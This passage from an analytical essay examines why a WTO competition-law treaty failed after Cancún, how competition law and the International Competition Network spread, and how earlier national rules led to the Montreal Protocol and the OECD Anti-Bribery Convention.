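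A treaty is also less useful to a country that already has a working competition authority. Under the effects doctrine, a state may apply its competition law to conduct abroad that harms competition in its own market. The United States and the EU had both done so several times. They could already act against a foreign cartel that overcharged their consumers, and a treaty would only have made this somewhat easier.

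A poor country with no competition authority could not do this, which is one reason to think, as Bradford does, that developing countries had the most to gain from an agreement. Experience therefore may not make governments more willing to sign, because it makes a treaty easier to comply with but can also make it less useful to them.

Countries' positions did not consistently match their experience with competition law. Japan, Canada and South Korea had competition laws and sided with the EU. India, which had had a monopolies statute since 1969, criticized the proposal, as did Nigeria, which had no general competition law. A proper test of whether experience mattered would compare the positions of all 146 members with the age of their laws and the size of their competition authorities. Damro treats developing countries largely as a group, so that account does not show whether those with working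 authorities were more willing to accept binding rules than the rest.

### Why patents and not competition?

The patent agreement, TRIPS, is the hardest case for the inexperience explanation. It also required developing countries to carry out expensive legal reforms, and many of them had previously given foreign inventors no protection. They accepted it anyway, under trade pressure and in return for concessions on farm goods and textiles. This suggests that inexperience and the cost of compliance are not enough on their own to stop a treaty.

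Bradford identifies five differences between the two negotiations.

| | Patents and copyright | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among great powers | The United States, the EU and Japan all wanted a deal | The EU wanted one and the United States resisted |
| Interest groups | Drug, film and software companies lobbied hard | Few companies or consumer groups took part |
| Linkage to other subjects | Winners and losers were clear, so the winners could offer compensation | Nobody knew who would win or by how much |
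| Temptation to cheat | High, so WTO enforcement was valuable | Low, so enforcement added little |
| Net benefit of a deal | High for its sponsors, with few alternatives | Uncertain, with several alternatives |

None of the five is about whether a government had regulated before, although the cost of building institutions is part of the last.

Companies lobbied differently on patents and competition. The push for patent rules came from a committee of twelve chief executives, who recruited allies in Europe and Japan. They knew what they wanted, because a drug company gains from strong patents every year and in every country. In competition law, a company's interest changes with the case, because it wants strict enforcement when its rivals merge but lenient enforcement when it merges itself. Microsoft spent years fighting the European competition authorities and later lobbied them to block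 Google's purchase of the advertising firm DoubleClick. Companies therefore saw more sense in lobbying over individual cases than over a treaty.

Regulated firms do not always press for a treaty that would bind their foreign rivals. American companies had been subject to antitrust law for a century, but hardly any asked for a treaty to extend it. In 2000, the International Chamber of Commerce and the OECD's business advisory committee jointly said that the WTO should not develop competition rules at that time. Competition officials at the European Commission were the main advocates of a treaty, with support from trade officials on both sides of the Atlantic.

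Cheating on shared competition rules can be less tempting than cheating on patent protection. Suppose that the United States and the EU each gain 3 if both adopt its own system, 2 if both adopt the other's, and 1 if they keep separate systems. If they settle on the American system, the EU gets 2 and would drop to 1 by leaving. In such a coordination game, neither side needs a court to hold it to the deal, but each has a reason to hold out for its own system beforehand. By contrast, a developing country that had promised to protect patents could gain by quietly letting local firms copy foreign drugs, so the sponsors needed a way to punish it.

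Competition law works like this only if governments enforce it fairly against foreigners. Bradford reports that American companies were involved in 25 per cent of the mergers notified to the European Commission between 1995 and 2005, but in only 12 per cent of those it prohibited. This is some evidence of fair enforcement, but prohibitions are rare, so a handful of cases could change the second figure considerably. We also cannot infer from the Commission's record how a new authority in a poorer country would treat a foreign firm competing with a national champion.

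The benefits of an agreement were also hard to demonstrate. A 2003 survey cited by Bradford found that a typical international merger was worth 3.9 billion euros and cost about 3.3 million euros in outside fees for merger reviews, less than a tenth of one per cent of the merger's value. That figure leaves out the cost of waiting for the reviews, which took seven months on average, but it helps to explain why big companies put up with the existing system instead of pushing hard for a single set of merger rules.

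### Was the patent agreement a usable precedent?

*International Antitrust and the WTO* (Guzman 2003) examined the same two subjects before Bradford did and drew the opposite lesson. Guzman assumes that governments look after their own companies and consumers and ignore everyone else's. In markets where a few firms have power over prices, a country with 45 per cent of the world's production and 20 per cent of its consumption will then want a weak competition law, because most of the people its companies overcharge live elsewhere. If those shares are reversed, it will want a strict one. Rich countries tend to export goods from these markets and poor countries to import them, so the two groups will disagree even if they agree on how competition law should work at home.

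Patents create the same conflict with the sides reversed. Countries that export inventions want strong protection, and countries that import them want weak protection. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency that deals only with intellectual property, tried for years to get the two sides to agree and failed. Negotiators succeeded once they moved the subject into the trade talks, where they could offer market access to the countries that stood to lose. Guzman concluded that a substantive competition agreement was unlikely outside the WTO or another forum where governments could offer such compensation.

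Bradford (2007), in *International Antitrust Negotiations and the False Hope of the WTO*, disputes that governments bend their competition laws much to suit their trade balance, and argues that an exporting country gains little from lax enforcement if importing countries can prosecute its companies themselves. Some talks failed because governments thought a treaty's disadvantages would outweigh its benefits. Others failed because governments disagreed about the terms and could not predict who would gain from them. The WTO might have coped with either the disagreement or the uncertainty alone, but the two together were much harder to resolve. A government that expects compensation has an incentive to exaggerate its losses, so bargaining makes the true losses harder to estimate.

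Guzman claimed only that the WTO made an agreement possible, so the failure of the WTO talks at Cancún does not refute that claim. The talks were a fair test of one part of the argument, though. The competition scholar Eleanor Fox had worried that some countries would stay away if an agreement came with WTO dispute settlement, and Guzman replied that negotiators could leave it out. Annex E excluded national authorities' decisions from dispute settlement, but most of the objectors still objected, so their main concern was evidently not the fear of WTO disputes over individual cases.

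Which countries supported a treaty is harder for Guzman to explain. If poor importing countries want strict international rules, they should have asked for a treaty while rich exporters resisted. Instead, the EU asked for one and poor countries refused.

Guzman has an answer to this in a footnote written before Cancún. He argues that a treaty that mainly made developing countries adopt and enforce competition laws at home would not serve their interests, because it would not protect their consumers from foreign companies. Annex E fit that description fairly closely. A treaty requiring the United States and the EU to prosecute their own export cartels would have tested the theory better, and developing countries might have had a reason to sign it whether or not they had a competition law of their own.

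## Did the later spread of competition law produce a treaty?

If developing countries refused binding competition rules at the WTO because they had no experience of competition law, their resistance should have weakened as they gained some. Governments have continued to pass competition laws since 2004, and their authorities cooperate much more than they used to, but no multilateral treaty has followed. The WTO's working group on trade and competition has been inactive since 2004, as Müller and Sporysheva note.

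### How far did competition law spread?

*Competition Law Around the World from 1889 to 2010* (Bradford and Chilton, 2018) reports that 51 countries had a competition law in 1990 and 126 had one in 2010, when they produced about 95 per cent of the world's output. UNCTAD's *Report on the implementation of the Set of Multilaterally Agreed Equitable Principles* (2025) gives a figure of around 140 countries, up from 24 in 1980. The Maldives, Cambodia, Lebanon and Mauritania all passed their first competition laws between 2020 and 2023. Guatemala followed in 2024, after more than 15 years of debate.

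Researchers disagree about the exact numbers because they define competition law differently. The economist Russell Pittman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Antitrust Enforcement Around the World* (2025), counts only about 40 in 1989. Bradford and Chilton include competition provisions in constitutions, criminal laws and rules for single industries. Büthe and Minhas (2015), in *The Global Diffusion of Competition Law*, count only laws that prohibit cartels and have the declared purpose of fostering competition. All these counts show rapid growth after 1990.

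*The International Diffusion of Competition Laws* (2010) reports that more than a hundred countries already had a competition law by 2006. Many of the governments that refused to negotiate at Cancún in 2003 therefore probably had a law already, but had not been enforcing it for long. This makes the years after 2004 an imperfect test of whether the spread of competition law leads to a treaty. They mainly test whether years of enforcement changed these governments' minds.

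We know much less about enforcement than about statutes. Bradford and Chilton score each country's competition law from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on powers and remedies, such as fines, prison sentences and private lawsuits, and half on the rules about mergers, dominant firms and anticompetitive agreements. Exemptions and defences lower the score. In 2010 Japan and Saudi Arabia shared the highest score, 0.95, while the United States scored between 0.6 and 0.8. China scored 0.94 in 2008, the year it introduced its first general competition law. The scores measure how much a statute covers, so a government can get a high score within a few months by copying a broad statute.

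Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2018), in *Competition Law Gone Global*, asked competition authorities for data and received some from 100 jurisdictions. They found that a small number of jurisdictions did most of the enforcing. Lebanon is an extreme example of the gap between having a law and using it. It passed its law in March 2022, but more than a year later UNCTAD reported that it had not yet set up an authority. Experience has spread since 2004, but not as far as the number of laws suggests.

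### Why did governments adopt these laws?

Many governments adopted a competition law because the EU asked them to. Countries that want to join the EU must adopt its competition rules along with the rest of its law. The EU makes similar demands of trading partners. In its 1995 customs union with the EU, Turkey promised to make its competition legislation compatible with the EU's. Turkey had no competition statute before the negotiations and adopted one to comply. By 2010 the EU had signed 88 trade agreements, not counting those solely among its own members, and 64 of them required the parties to have or adopt a competition law.

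The EU's rules were also easy to copy. They are detailed, which helps an authority with inexperienced staff, and they already exist in French, Spanish and Portuguese. By 2010, about half of the non-EU countries with a competition law used distinctive phrases from EU law and none from American law, while only a tenth did the reverse.

Some governments had their own reasons to adopt competition laws. Jenny's *Competition and Competition Policy in a Globalised World* describes how developing countries sold state companies in the 1990s and 2000s, often under pressure from international donors. Large foreign firms were sometimes the only buyers with enough money. Officials then found that multinationals dominated industries such as cement and beer, and that the government needed a law to deal with them. Research on international cartels also gave officials a better idea of how much price-fixing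 abroad cost their consumers.

It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. Bradford and Chilton (2021), in *Regulating Antitrust Through Trade Agreements*, point out that competition laws and trade agreements multiplied in the same period. This could be because trade agreements spread the laws, or because governments that were opening their markets wanted both.

Turkey made a binding promise before it passed its competition law, which counts against the idea that governments need experience before they will bind themselves. In return it got access to the EU's market, which a competition agreement at the WTO would not have offered on its own. Most Eastern European governments also supported the EU's proposal in the WTO working group, according to Grollier and Somasundaram (2017), in *Trade and Competition Policy*. Their laws were new, but many of these governments were preparing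 to join the EU and would soon have to follow its rules anyway.

### A network of agencies instead of a treaty

While the EU was seeking a WTO agreement, the United States was helping to build an alternative. In 2000 an American advisory committee recommended a forum where competition officials could consult one another and outside experts. The following year the United States and competition agencies from 13 other jurisdictions launched the International Competition Network (ICN), as Ferguson (2025), then chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, recalled in *Competition in the 21st Century*.

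The ICN's members are competition authorities rather than states. Any authority that enforces a competition law can join without a treaty, a vote in parliament or its foreign ministry's signature. Well over a hundred authorities now belong. The network of AI safety institutes also consists of agencies.

Working groups on subjects such as mergers and cartels do most of the ICN's work. Officials from the member authorities lead these groups, with private lawyers, economists and academics as advisers. A group drafts recommended practices, asks the other members for comments and presents the text at the annual conference, where members adopt it by consensus. Each authority then decides whether to follow it. The ICN has no permanent secretariat like the WTO's, and it cannot inspect a member or rule on a dispute.

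This arrangement avoids some of the difficulties that stopped the WTO talks. Nobody at an ICN meeting can trade a merger rule for a cut in farm subsidies, and an authority that finds a recommendation too demanding can ignore it without breaking a legal promise. But authorities can only do what their own laws allow. If a recommendation requires a new statute, the authority has to persuade its government and parliament, which did not agree to the recommendation.

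### From recommendation to national rule: merger notification

Mergers were a natural subject for the ICN because companies often have to notify several authorities of the same deal. Grollier and Somasundaram mention that Gillette's merger with Wilkinson needed clearance from 14 authorities. Some countries required notification even when a deal had almost nothing to do with their markets, for instance because they counted a company's worldwide sales.

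In 2002 the ICN's members adopted the first three of their *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification and Review Procedures*, and they added others over the next few years. Under one of the first three, an authority should review only mergers with a material connection to its territory, judged by the local business of at least two of the merging companies or of the company being bought. Under another, notification thresholds should use objective figures such as sales or assets. A company can look these up, whereas its market share depends on how one defines the market.

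Suppose a company with large sales in a country buys another that has never sold anything there. If the country's threshold counts only the buyer's sales, the companies must notify the merger and perhaps wait months for approval. Under the ICN's recommendation, they would not have to notify it.

Brazil and Germany both changed their rules in the direction the ICN recommended. In 2005 Brazil's competition tribunal reinterpreted the existing statute so that only sales within Brazil counted towards its turnover threshold. Germany needed legislation, and in 2009 it added a second domestic threshold, which required at least two of the companies to have significant German sales. The German change was part of a law to reduce paperwork for small and medium-sized businesses, so the government had a reason to make it even without the ICN.

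These cases show national rules moving closer to the recommendation, but not how much the ICN contributed or how many other countries did the same. Bradford and Chilton's index doesn't settle this either, because it records whether companies must notify a merger and whether they must do so before completing it, but not whether the thresholds depend on local sales. Ferguson claims "substantial alignment across the globe" on procedures for antitrust investigations. He may be right, but he was speaking at the ICN's own conference as head of one of the agencies that founded it.

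Merger notification is also an easy subject for voluntary cooperation. An authority that stops reviewing irrelevant mergers saves staff time and loses little except perhaps some filing fees. A government that gives up its exemption for export cartels, however, may cost its own companies money to benefit foreign consumers. Success with merger notification is therefore weak evidence that voluntary cooperation could end exemptions for export cartels.

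### The binding rules that did appear

Governments did accept binding competition rules, but in smaller groups. Grollier and Somasundaram describe binding agreements as having few members, usually neighbours or countries at similar levels of development, and voluntary frameworks as having many.

Regional organisations have gone furthest. Bradford and Chilton identify seven with some form of competition policy: the EU, the European Economic Area, the Andean Community, the Caribbean Community, the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, and two West African organisations. The EU has the strongest regime. The European Commission can investigate and fine a company without first going to court, although the company can appeal. In the EU and the European Economic Area, regional and national law can apply to the same conduct, while the other regional regimes generally cover different matters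 from national law.

The West African Economic and Monetary Union modelled its competition rules and institutions on the EU's. In Bradford and Chilton's index for 2010, Benin, a member of the union, scored 0.14, the lowest of any country with a competition law. That score reflects only national law. Benin had very little competition law of its own, but it had accepted regional rules that went well beyond anything under discussion at Cancún.

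Central American countries followed with their first regional competition regulation, adopted in 2020 and in effect from 2021. In 2023, African governments adopted a competition protocol to their continental free trade agreement. The protocol prohibits anticompetitive practices across the planned single market, but adoption alone does not bind any government, and enforcing the protocol across 54 countries will take much longer than drafting it did.

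Competition chapters in ordinary trade agreements are more common, but many demand less. In *Designing Competition Clauses in Preferential Trade Agreements*, Wang examined 319 trade agreements from 1960 to 2015 and found that their competition clauses varied widely. Bradford and Büthe therefore recorded several features separately, including whether an agreement requires its parties to maintain a competition law and an enforcement agency, and whether its dispute settlement procedure covers competition.

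Some trade agreements impose obligations on competition but exclude them from dispute settlement. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which came into force among Asian and Pacific economies in 2022, does this, as does the agreement that replaced NAFTA.

These chapters change hardly anything for the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) told the OECD that they are not intended to affect either side's ability to enforce its antitrust law and do not conflict with existing American law. It did say they had contributed to cooperation agreements with Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Peru and South Korea. In Downs and colleagues' terms, such a chapter is shallow for the United States, whereas the EU's agreement with Turkey was deep for Turkey, which had to create a whole body of law.

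### Was experience not enough, or was a treaty no longer needed?

One explanation for the missing treaty is that experience with competition law was never enough to produce one, and the history of the UN Set supports this. Grollier and Somasundaram report that developing countries wanted to make the Set binding soon after its adoption in 1980, and that developed countries repeatedly resisted. Most of the 24 countries with a competition law at that time were developed ones, so the governments asking for binding rules were those with the least experience. By 2003 many developing countries were refusing rules that the EU wanted. Governments' positions seem to have depended more on what a treaty would require, and of whom, than on how long they had been regulating.

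Another explanation is that voluntary cooperation made a treaty unnecessary. This is plausible for the largest authorities, which can act against foreign companies under their own laws and usually get help from one another, but less so for small countries. Jenny, who chaired the WTO working group, writes that rich countries are reluctant to sign cooperation agreements with small developing countries because they expect to do most of the work and get little in return. He argues that developing countries' distrust of competition policy has largely faded since 2003 and that they now more widely accept the need for a multilateral solution.

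Voluntary cooperation could make a treaty less likely even if it doesn't meet every country's needs. Suppose full cooperation is worth 10 each to a large country and a small one, and voluntary cooperation already gives the large country 8 but the small country only 2. A treaty would secure full cooperation, but negotiation and lost freedom would reduce each country's benefit by 3. The small country would therefore gain 5 from the treaty, and the large country would lose 1. The small country could make up the large country's loss with a concession on another subject, but only in a wider negotiation. The Doha Round was supposed to provide one, but it stalled.

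Jenny's account suggests that experience changed some governments' attitudes, but he had long been involved in the WTO effort and does not say how many governments changed. At least one developing country, Algeria, clearly wants a treaty. In its contribution to the OECD's *Competition Provisions in Trade Agreements* (2019), it called for binding competition rules at the WTO. Algeria was not a WTO member at the time, so it could not have made the proposal there itself.

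The experienced authorities also still disagree about substance. In his 2025 speech to the ICN, Ferguson criticised the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes obligations on large online platforms without waiting for evidence that they have harmed competition. He complained that five of the seven companies it then covered were American. After more than two decades in the same network, the United States and the EU still disagree about when a government should intervene, even if they agree on how to run an investigation. Voluntary convergence therefore can't be the only reason there is no treaty.

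On balance, the evidence suggests that governments' experience of competition law at home was not enough to produce a treaty, and voluntary cooperation helps to explain why the large authorities felt little need to try again. But the years since 2004 are an imperfect test, because nobody has asked WTO members to vote on a new proposal. The General Council's ban on negotiations was to last as long as the Doha Round, which dragged on without a conclusion. By the time trade ministers allowed for new subjects in 2015, the delegates who had worked on competition before 2003 had left Geneva, and little knowledge of the earlier talks remained in their missions to the WTO.

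## When did national rules come first and a treaty follow?

The United States had regulated competition for more than a century without seeking a treaty on it, but on two other subjects it regulated early and then pressed other governments until they accepted binding rules. In 1978 it banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. In 1977 it made bribing foreign officials a crime, and the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention followed in 1997. Most of the other governments that signed each treaty had regulated its subject much less than the United States had, or not at all.

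### What did the aerosol ban teach?

CFCs seemed ideal industrial chemicals because they are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. Companies used them in refrigerators, insulating foam, electronics factories and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet radiation. A single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules because it acts as a catalyst.

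In the mid-1970s, spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption, according to the Federal Register (1993), the US government's official journal. In March 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency, the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses, which cut the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95 per cent. Canada, Norway and Sweden soon introduced their own restrictions.

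Before the ban, DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. These large numbers made any regulation sound ruinous, but they measured the whole sector, not the cost of a single rule. The EPA did estimate that cost, in figures published by CPSC. It expected the aerosol industry to lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save $58 million to $240 million.

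The chemical producers did suffer, though. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the fall in demand left them with too many factories, and CFC prices then stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. European producers could still sell CFCs for spray cans. By one estimate, American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market.

The government learned less from the ban about the cost of a wider treaty. Falkner (2005) points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that aerosol makers could switch with little technical difficulty. Refrigeration was harder, and the alternatives DuPont's scientists had identified by the late 1970s were all too toxic or too expensive. Experience did show that a national ban was not enough. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than cancelled out the earlier reduction.

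### Why did American producers change sides?

The ban alone did not make American producers want a treaty. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend controls beyond aerosols, DuPont and other companies formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the plan. Pressure for new rules then eased for several years, as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, after spending about $70 million on it in the late 1970s.

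In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began systematically reviewing the evidence. They concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. Joe Steed, one of the two scientists, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first, and so did the Alliance's director.

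They had good reason to think so. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, explained in his 2005 testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that the EPA did not have to prove that CFCs caused harm. A 1977 law let it regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The Alliance, which by then represented about 500 companies, accepted international controls in September 1986, and DuPont announced its own change of policy soon afterwards.

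DuPont also had a commercial reason to support a treaty. It earned little from the common CFCs, and it expected that substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and that only a few large companies could make them. But customers would not buy the substitutes as long as CFCs were cheap and legal. DuPont always said that it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to its commercial interests and the threat of regulation, but in 1986 all three gave DuPont reason to support a treaty, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

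DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to phase out CFCs, while the EPA wanted ten. It accepted the Montreal Protocol partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law, and its support depended on assurances that the treaty would not favour European producers. The prospect of another national rule seems to have done more to change DuPont's position than the old ban, though that ban had shown the company what a purely national rule could cost it.

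### Was the treaty easier for the country that had acted first?

A country that already has a national rule often has less to change when it joins a treaty. But the Montreal Protocol gave the United States no credit for the CFC cuts it had made in 1978, because reductions were measured from a more recent year. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), the parties promised to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998.

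Suppose two countries each used 100 units of CFCs in the mid-1970s, half of them in spray cans. One bans CFC spray cans, which cuts that half by 95 per cent and leaves the country using 52.5 units. The other does nothing. If a treaty then requires both to halve their current use, the second country can comply just by giving up CFC spray cans. The first must cut its use to 26.25 units, and almost all of the reduction must come from refrigerators, foam and electronics, where CFCs are harder to replace.

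The real difference was smaller, because the European Community had agreed in 1980 to cut its aerosol use by 30 per cent. Still, the United States pressed for deep cuts after it had already made its easiest ones. Low compliance costs therefore do not explain the American position well.

The US government was also divided. In 1987 some officials tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick dismissed, arguing, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. American industry stayed out of it. After ridicule in Congress and the press, President Reagan personally reaffirmed support for strong controls. Richard Smith, a senior State Department official at the time, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that thorough preparation had given the negotiators a coherent strategy with significant support at home.

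### Why did the European Community hold back?

Benedick calls the twelve-member European Community the main opponent of controls and attributes this to its close ties with three producers: Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany. Company executives sat on official delegations, and the Americans once came across a Community negotiating instruction written on Atochem's letterhead.

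Benedick was not a neutral observer. Robert Reinstein, another American negotiator, gave a different account in an oral history published by ADST, which collects American diplomats' memories of their work. He thought that Benedick took the dispute too personally, and that it was partly a trade negotiation between governments whose companies were ready to sell substitutes and governments whose companies were not. ICI did not have its substitutes yet, and European producers suspected that DuPont had changed its position because of a technical breakthrough.

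The longest argument was about what the treaty should limit. The Community wanted to limit production, while the United States wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The Community exported about 40 per cent of what it made. If it produced 100 units and had to cut production to 60, it could stop exporting and still supply its own customers in full. Countries that depended on those exports would bear the whole reduction. A limit on consumption would have made Europeans use less.

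Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out a compromise that would limit both production and consumption. Neither could propose it under his instructions, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

The Community was not united either. In 1985 a conference in Vienna adopted a general ozone convention and a resolution calling for a binding protocol by 1987. Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped pass the resolution, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on Benedick's book about the negotiations.

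### Do interests predict who supported the protocol?

*The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) offers an account of these positions that does not mention regulatory experience. It sorts states by how vulnerable they are to a form of pollution and how much reducing it would cost them.

| | Low cost of reduction | High cost of reduction |
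|---|---|---|
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher: demands strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but finds it expensive |
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander: has little at stake | Dragger: resists strict rules |

For ozone, they measured vulnerability by rates of skin cancer, which ultraviolet radiation can cause. They measured costs relative to the size of each country's economy. The sorting was fairly rough, because skin cancer has other causes and they had no early figures for Austria or the Netherlands.

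Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) report in *National Self-interest* that their predictions about ozone were "largely borne out". Their explanation worked less well for acid rain, where it accounted only for the "pushers", the countries that wanted strict international rules. When Rowlands applied it to climate policy, 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. Rowlands distinguished three kinds of response, so random guessing would have got about eight right.

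The United States and West Germany were among the countries that fit the ozone predictions badly. The scheme classified the United States as an intermediate and West Germany as a dragger, but both supported large reductions by the end of the negotiations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta find that governments became more willing to accept strict rules as the cost of reducing CFCs fell. Experience may be part of that explanation for the United States, since the 1970s controversy over aerosols first prompted DuPont to look for substitutes. But West Germany changed its position without ever having had an American-style ban.

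The scheme also suggests why national rules and support for a treaty might go together even if neither causes the other. A government whose citizens are vulnerable and whose costs are low has good reasons both to ban spray cans at home and to ask other countries for a treaty. Sweden and Norway restricted aerosols early and later pushed for international controls, but this does not show that their experience with domestic controls led them to support international ones.

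### Why did almost nobody copy the American bribery law?

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 made it a crime for American companies and individuals to pay foreign officials to win or keep business. Its record-keeping rules also made bribes harder to hide. *Easier Done Than Said* (Gutterman, 2012) traces the law to the Watergate scandal, which had made American voters unusually sensitive to corruption. A 1975 Senate resolution had already called for negotiations on international rules in the GATT, but the executive branch doubted that GATT members would ever agree.

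Other rich countries punished the bribery of their own officials but tolerated, and often subsidised, the bribery of foreign ones. About half the members of the OECD, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. If a company paid tax at 40 per cent, a deductible bribe of $1 million reduced its tax bill by $400,000.

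Gutterman describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. A company wins more contracts if it bribes, whatever its rivals do. But if they all bribe, they all pay and the bribes largely cancel out. They could all be better off if nobody bribed, except perhaps inefficient companies that could not win contracts any other way. A ban in one country does not solve this, because foreign rivals can still bribe.

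American companies therefore fought the law from the start. They complained that it imposed American morals on other countries, that it was vague and that it cost them business. A White House task force under President Carter estimated the cost to the United States at $1 billion a year. The companies also argued that bribery called for an international agreement rather than a unilateral ban.

They failed to get the law repealed because, according to Gutterman, no politician could defend repeal in public. The head of Transparency International's American branch told her that no member of Congress would want an opponent to say that he "had voted in favor of committing bribery." In 1988 Congress amended the law and urged the president to seek an agreement among OECD members.

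### What changed in the 1990s?

By 1988 the United States had the world's largest economy and more than ten years' experience with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). American businesses wanted their foreign competitors bound by similar rules, and Congress had asked for negotiations. Even so, a treaty took nearly another decade, so these conditions were not enough.

Gutterman writes that American business came to support international rules between 1994 and 2001. If the law could not be repealed, a treaty was the best remaining way to remove the disadvantage. European politics was changing as well. In 1994 OECD members adopted a non-binding recommendation against foreign bribery, and European justice ministers meeting in Malta laid the groundwork for a wider programme against corruption. In 1996 the OECD recommended that its members stop allowing tax deductions for bribes. By the time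 treaty negotiations began, governments had already accepted the principle in non-binding form.

Researchers give different explanations of how the United States got other countries to adopt similar rules. Abbott and Snidal (2002), in *Values and Interests*, argue that the explanation requires both moral conviction and self-interest. Lady (2022) puts more emphasis on pressure, describing a campaign that combined talk of liberal values with "realist tactics to compel OECD member states" to ban foreign bribery. These accounts are compatible, because a government is easier to pressure when it cannot defend bribery in public.

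The choice of forum probably helped. The WTO took no action on bribery in the same decade, which Abbott (2001), in *Rule-Making in the WTO*, attributes in large part to the political incentives of the major powers. The OECD was a smaller group, and most of the American companies' main competitors were based in its member countries. Its convention still covers fairly few countries, but they account for more than two-thirds of world exports. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026) counts 47, including Ukraine, which is still joining.

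For most of these governments, the treaty came before the national law. *Toward an Interest Group Theory* (2019) says that other states passed laws against foreign bribery after the OECD Convention and a later United Nations convention, largely because the treaties required them to.

### What did peer review find?

Governments may be tempted to break a promise to stop bribery, because ignoring their own exporters' bribes may help those exporters win contracts. The Convention's preamble, as quoted by Pieth (2014) in *The OECD Convention on Bribery*, therefore makes equivalence among the parties' measures an essential purpose and calls for monitoring and follow-up. A working group of the parties does the monitoring. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, it meets four times a year to adopt reports on individual countries and to hear what those countries have done since their last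 report.

The reviews cover enforcement as well as statutes. In 2025 the group found that Belgium had made significant legislative reforms but had not sanctioned any company for foreign bribery since 2013, according to MLex's *Belgian companies not 'incentivized' to fight bribery, says OECD group* (2025). The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) shows that the group then asked Belgium to report back in writing in March 2027.

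The reviewers found that Italian prosecutors had only five years to bring a case against a company, compared with 15 for an individual. The National Law Review describes a case in which individuals faced prosecution after the time limit for charging their company had run out.

Enforcement has been uneven across the parties. The UNCAC Coalition (2019), a network of anti-corruption groups, cites OECD data showing that the parties had resolved 890 foreign bribery cases since 1999. Of these, 695 (78 per cent) ended in a settlement or another arrangement without a trial. Only 15 of the 44 parties had ever used such an arrangement, so those 15 accounted for more than three-quarters of all the cases and the other 29 for at most 195.

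The United States was among the most active enforcers. In 2010, companies paid a record $1.8 billion in penalties and repayments under the FCPA, 33 years after Congress passed the law. Even the country with the most experience took a long time to enforce its law on this scale.

Lady concludes that the campaign against foreign bribery is bound to fail because governments will put their national interests first in the biggest cases. That seems too strong, since most of the parties had no foreign bribery offence before the treaty and together they have since resolved hundreds of cases. But Belgium and Italy have experienced prosecutors, so a lack of expertise can't be the main reason for their weak enforcement. The working group's peer reviews can expose a government's reluctance to prosecute its own exporters, but the group cannot bring cases itself.

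### Whose experience mattered?

In both cases, the experience of regulating that mattered most was that of the United States, the country asking for the treaty. It gave American companies a reason to want their rivals bound and American officials a working law to point to. The other governments did not need the same experience before they signed. Looking only at whether each signatory had regulated beforehand would miss how one country's domestic law can affect many other countries' decisions.

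American experience was not enough on its own, however. The producers accepted international controls eight years after the aerosol ban, and the OECD adopted its convention twenty years after the FCPA.

Substitutes for CFCs made a large difference to the ozone treaty. Once the industry conceded that it could develop them within about five years, opponents could no longer say that a phase-out was impossible. The substitutes also turned out to be cheaper to adopt than many had feared, partly because CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But a company that loses a contract because it won't pay a bribe can't buy a substitute for the bribe, and governments signed the bribery convention anyway. Substitutes can make a treaty easier to accept, but they are not always necessary.

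Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the basis of a plausible theory and an alarming discovery, before there was proof of harm. Benedick recalls that the models of the time predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions, and that most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly. Conclusive evidence that CFCs were responsible arrived in March 1988, six months after the signing, and helped persuade governments to tighten the treaty.

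Market power also helped, especially with countries that might have stayed out. The protocol banned trade in CFCs with non-parties and provided for limits on products containing them. Reinstein explains that without such limits, a country like South Korea could have refused to join and sold Americans refrigerators made with cheap CFCs. He says the parties never had to impose the restrictions because everyone eventually joined. But the United States had a huge market all the while other governments ignored its bribery law, so market power cannot explain why they changed their minds when they did.

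Inexperienced governments could sign either treaty, but the ozone treaty was also much easier for them to comply with. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, and they had little reason to resist once they could sell something more profitable. Governments that signed the bribery convention, however, had to investigate their own exporters over contracts they might have wanted them to win.

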